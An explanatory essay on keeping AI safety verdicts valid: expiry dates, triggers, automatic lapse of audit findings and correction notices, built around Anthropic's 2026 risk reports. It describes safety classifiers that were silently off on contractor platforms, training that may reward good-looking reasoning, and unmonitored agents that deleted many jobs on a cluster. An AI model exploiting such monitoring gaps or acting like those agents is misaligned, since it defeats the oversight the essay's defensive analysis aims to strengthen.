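The most obvious reason a verdict stops holding is a new model version, because tests of version 2.1 are only indirect evidence about version 2.2. New tools or permissions can make each failure more harmful, even if failures are no more frequent. Safeguards weaken when someone switches off a filter, and a new attack can defeat a system that has not changed.

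Sometimes the evidence behind a verdict turns out to be faulty. thezvi reports that Anthropic found it had accidentally let Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning influence its rewards in 5.1% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so any verdict that relied on reading that reasoning has weaker support than it seemed to. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all instances of this problem, then found more.

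A writer can turn each of these dangers into a validity condition. The table does this for the bank's agent, with invented limits.

| What could change | Validity condition | What ends the verdict or triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent is version 2.1 | Any update ends the verdict until someone repeats the tests |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can't move money | The verdict ends when anyone grants that power |
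| Safeguards | The filters run on every conversation, including those of staff and contractors | A daily test message gets past the filters |
| Attacks | No published attack works on this version | A report of one starts a review within two working days |
| Evidence | The grader catches at least 90% of forbidden replies | A recheck finds a lower figure, and the writer corrects the verdict from its first day |

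An expiry date covers changes that none of these triggers catches. Suppose such changes happen at random, once every ten months on average. The chance that the verdict still holds after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/10), which is about 82% after two months and 55% after six. If the bank wants at least an 80% chance, the verdict should expire after about two months. The writer will usually have to guess the rate of unnoticed changes, and should say that it is a guess.

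The period for which a verdict is valid should start at the cutoff date of its evidence, which may be well before publication. Anthropic stated that its 2025 pilot report relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, although it kept editing the text after that. The verdict should also include a fallback for when it expires, such as having an employee approve each of the agent's actions. Expiry means only that nobody has recently shown the agent to be safe, not that the agent is dangerous.

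### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a safeguard that was missing while the company's verdicts relied on it. The safeguard was blocking classifiers, programs that check conversations and stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and judge the replies.

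The figures of roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges come from Anthropic. thezvi traces them to section 4.5.8.2.2 of the report, and The Next Web and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) give the same numbers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 threat actors are people with only basic technical training.

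The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The contractors' conversations would therefore have looked harmless to anyone counting flags. A count of zero from this group was a warning sign, because even a classifier that wrongly flagged one exchange in 10,000 would have produced about 13,000 flags.

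Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included real-time classifiers and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions". The contractors were exempt in practice, but Anthropic hadn't vetted them. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has changed its rating of the risk in February to "low". The gap had existed for nine months when the report appeared, so the original rating was already wrong when it was published.

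Readers in February had no way to know this. A careful reader could have asked whether the classifiers covered every route to the models, but nothing in the report suggested that contractors were an exception. In its report on the launch of these safeguards, Anthropic had promised to monitor "the extent to which the key points in this report continue to hold". That was sensible, but Anthropic didn't say how it would check, or how soon it would tell readers if a check failed.

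The gap ended in April, and the public learned of it on 14 August. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows such a delay. Under the July version, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and generally uses the next report to disclose departures from the safeguards it has described. It publishes a separate analysis between reports when a new model poses significantly more risk or is significantly more capable, but a failed safeguard isn't one of the triggers. Each report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a failure discovered just after one cut-off might stay out of the reports for about seven months.

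Anthropic then looked for harm by having its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to try to make the models misbehave. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but the check is weakest where it matters most. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have given them what they needed. Thirty of the 378 transcripts were clean, but about 34 of the rest could still be bad. The review could also miss anything Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and accounts of the review don't give the model's sensitivity.

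Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes building a weapon would take sustained help. thezvi doubts the general argument, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The discovery also made Anthropic think there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a good reason to raise the rating even if no contractor did anything wrong, because the earlier verdict depended on the company knowing where its safeguards were running.

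### Findings that lapse automatically

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which audit findings stop applying when their assumptions fail, without waiting for the next audit. The auditor lists the conditions under which a finding is valid and defines which changes are big enough to matter. When one of those changes occurs, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. A simpler option is to give every certificate an end date.

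How often something is checked would depend on how fast it changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and review releases and incidents as they happened. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the settings and the model's behaviour through the API.

Automatic lapse would have helped with the contractor gap only if something had detected that the classifiers were off. Anthropic could not have reported a failure it didn't know about, and an auditor who watched only the public API would have seen the classifiers working. The certificate would have needed a condition covering the contractors' platforms and a test that ran there. One such test is to use every route each day to send a message that the classifiers should block, and to treat a missing block or log entry as a failure.

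Other incidents suggest that companies often find these problems by luck. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered a group of unmonitored AI agents on a sensitive computing cluster only after one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had used a stolen key to access Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also misconfigured filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

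Gradual changes in behaviour are even harder to catch. Suppose the bank repeats a set of 300 attempts every week on an agent that fails 0.1% of the time. If an update raises the rate to 1%, the next run has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. But the unchanged agent would also show one in about 26% of weeks, so if the bank withdrew the verdict after any failure, it would do so wrongly about once a month. If the rate only doubled, to 0.2%, the run would have a 45% chance of showing a failure, and that failure would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that changes in AI systems can be subtle, and that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new certificate.

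### Revoked certificates and withdrawn audit opinions

Websites use security certificates to prove to a browser that it has reached the right site. If someone steals a site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this protects visitors only if their browsers check for the revocation. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Yabing Liu and colleagues found that desktop browsers often didn't check, and that none of the mobile browsers they tested ever did. Chrome's built-in list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

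Many browsers that did check accepted the certificate if they got no answer, and an attacker who controls the connection can block the answer. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Website owners were slow too. Liang Zhang and colleagues found in 2014 that three weeks after the announcement of Heartbleed, a flaw that could expose secret keys, more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates were still unrevoked.

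The industry has since improved the lists and made certificates expire sooner. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 in 2029. A browser can check an expiry date without contacting anyone, so expiry still works when the notice doesn't arrive.

When an audit opinion is withdrawn, people have to pass on the news instead. An American listed company must make an announcement within four business days if it concludes that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts, or if its auditor tells it that they should no longer rely on an audit report. If the company won't make the necessary disclosures, the auditor is supposed to notify regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report. Investors do hear such news. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and colleagues (2004) studied 403 corrections to company accounts from the late 1990s and found that share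 prices fell by an average of about 9% over two days.

But companies can avoid the announcement by judging an error too small to make the old accounts unreliable and correcting it in the next accounts. According to a 2022 statement by Paul Munter, then acting chief accountant of the US markets regulator, these corrections rose from about 35% of all corrections in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Many of the errors may have been minor, but the people who decide this have an incentive to judge them minor.

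AI verdicts can borrow from both systems. A marketplace can give a "clean" label a short lifetime, like a certificate, and the software that runs a skill can check the label before each run instead of only at installation. A bank or a board needs a notice addressed to it, so assessors should keep a list of who received each verdict. They also need to correct the original document, because copies of it last. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in which biomedical papers cited research after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

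### What a correction notice should contain

Anthropic added a changelog to its risk update on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it. In one entry, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. The changelog is prompt, dated and easy to find, on the page before the contents. But Anthropic doesn't explain there whether the narrower test affects the risk rating.

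A correction notice should state what changed, since when, which decisions may be affected and what to do now. It should also give a new conclusion to replace the old one. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read that a warehouse fire had started near stored paint and gas, and later read that there had been no paint or gas. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but fewer did so when the correction gave another cause.

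For the bank, with invented details, the notice might be:

"Correction, 7 December 2026: our October verdict on version 2.1 of the agent no longer applies to the mobile app. The developer's filters have been off in the app since 9 November, and we tested the agent only with them on. The verdict still applies to the website. If you offer the agent in your app, we recommend switching it off there and reviewing all app conversations since 9 November. We don't yet know how often the agent produces forbidden content without the filters, and will report on this by 21 December."

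The bank uses the start date to determine how far back to look. If the October test itself had been faulty, the notice would have to cover every decision since October, including the decision to buy the agent.

### When corrections come too often

Readers who get too many notices may stop taking them in. *Public Health Communications and Alert Fatigue* (2013), by Janet Baseman and colleagues, found that for each additional public health message that health workers received per week, their odds of recalling a given message were about 41% lower. If verdicts expire often, hurried assessors may also renew them without repeating the work.

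The assessor can limit the notices to changes that would alter what a particular reader does. The bank needs to hear about the filters in its app, but not about new page numbers. The assessor can record all other changes in a public, dated log, where journalists and rival assessors can see whether it has been classing serious errors as minor. For an urgent failure, the assessor should send the notice before the investigation is finished, even if it has to send a second one later.

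Corrections can also damage the developer's reputation. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failed safeguards. Some rivals may have had fewer failures, and others may not have looked for them. If buyers count corrections against a developer without asking how it found the errors, they will favour the developers that check least.
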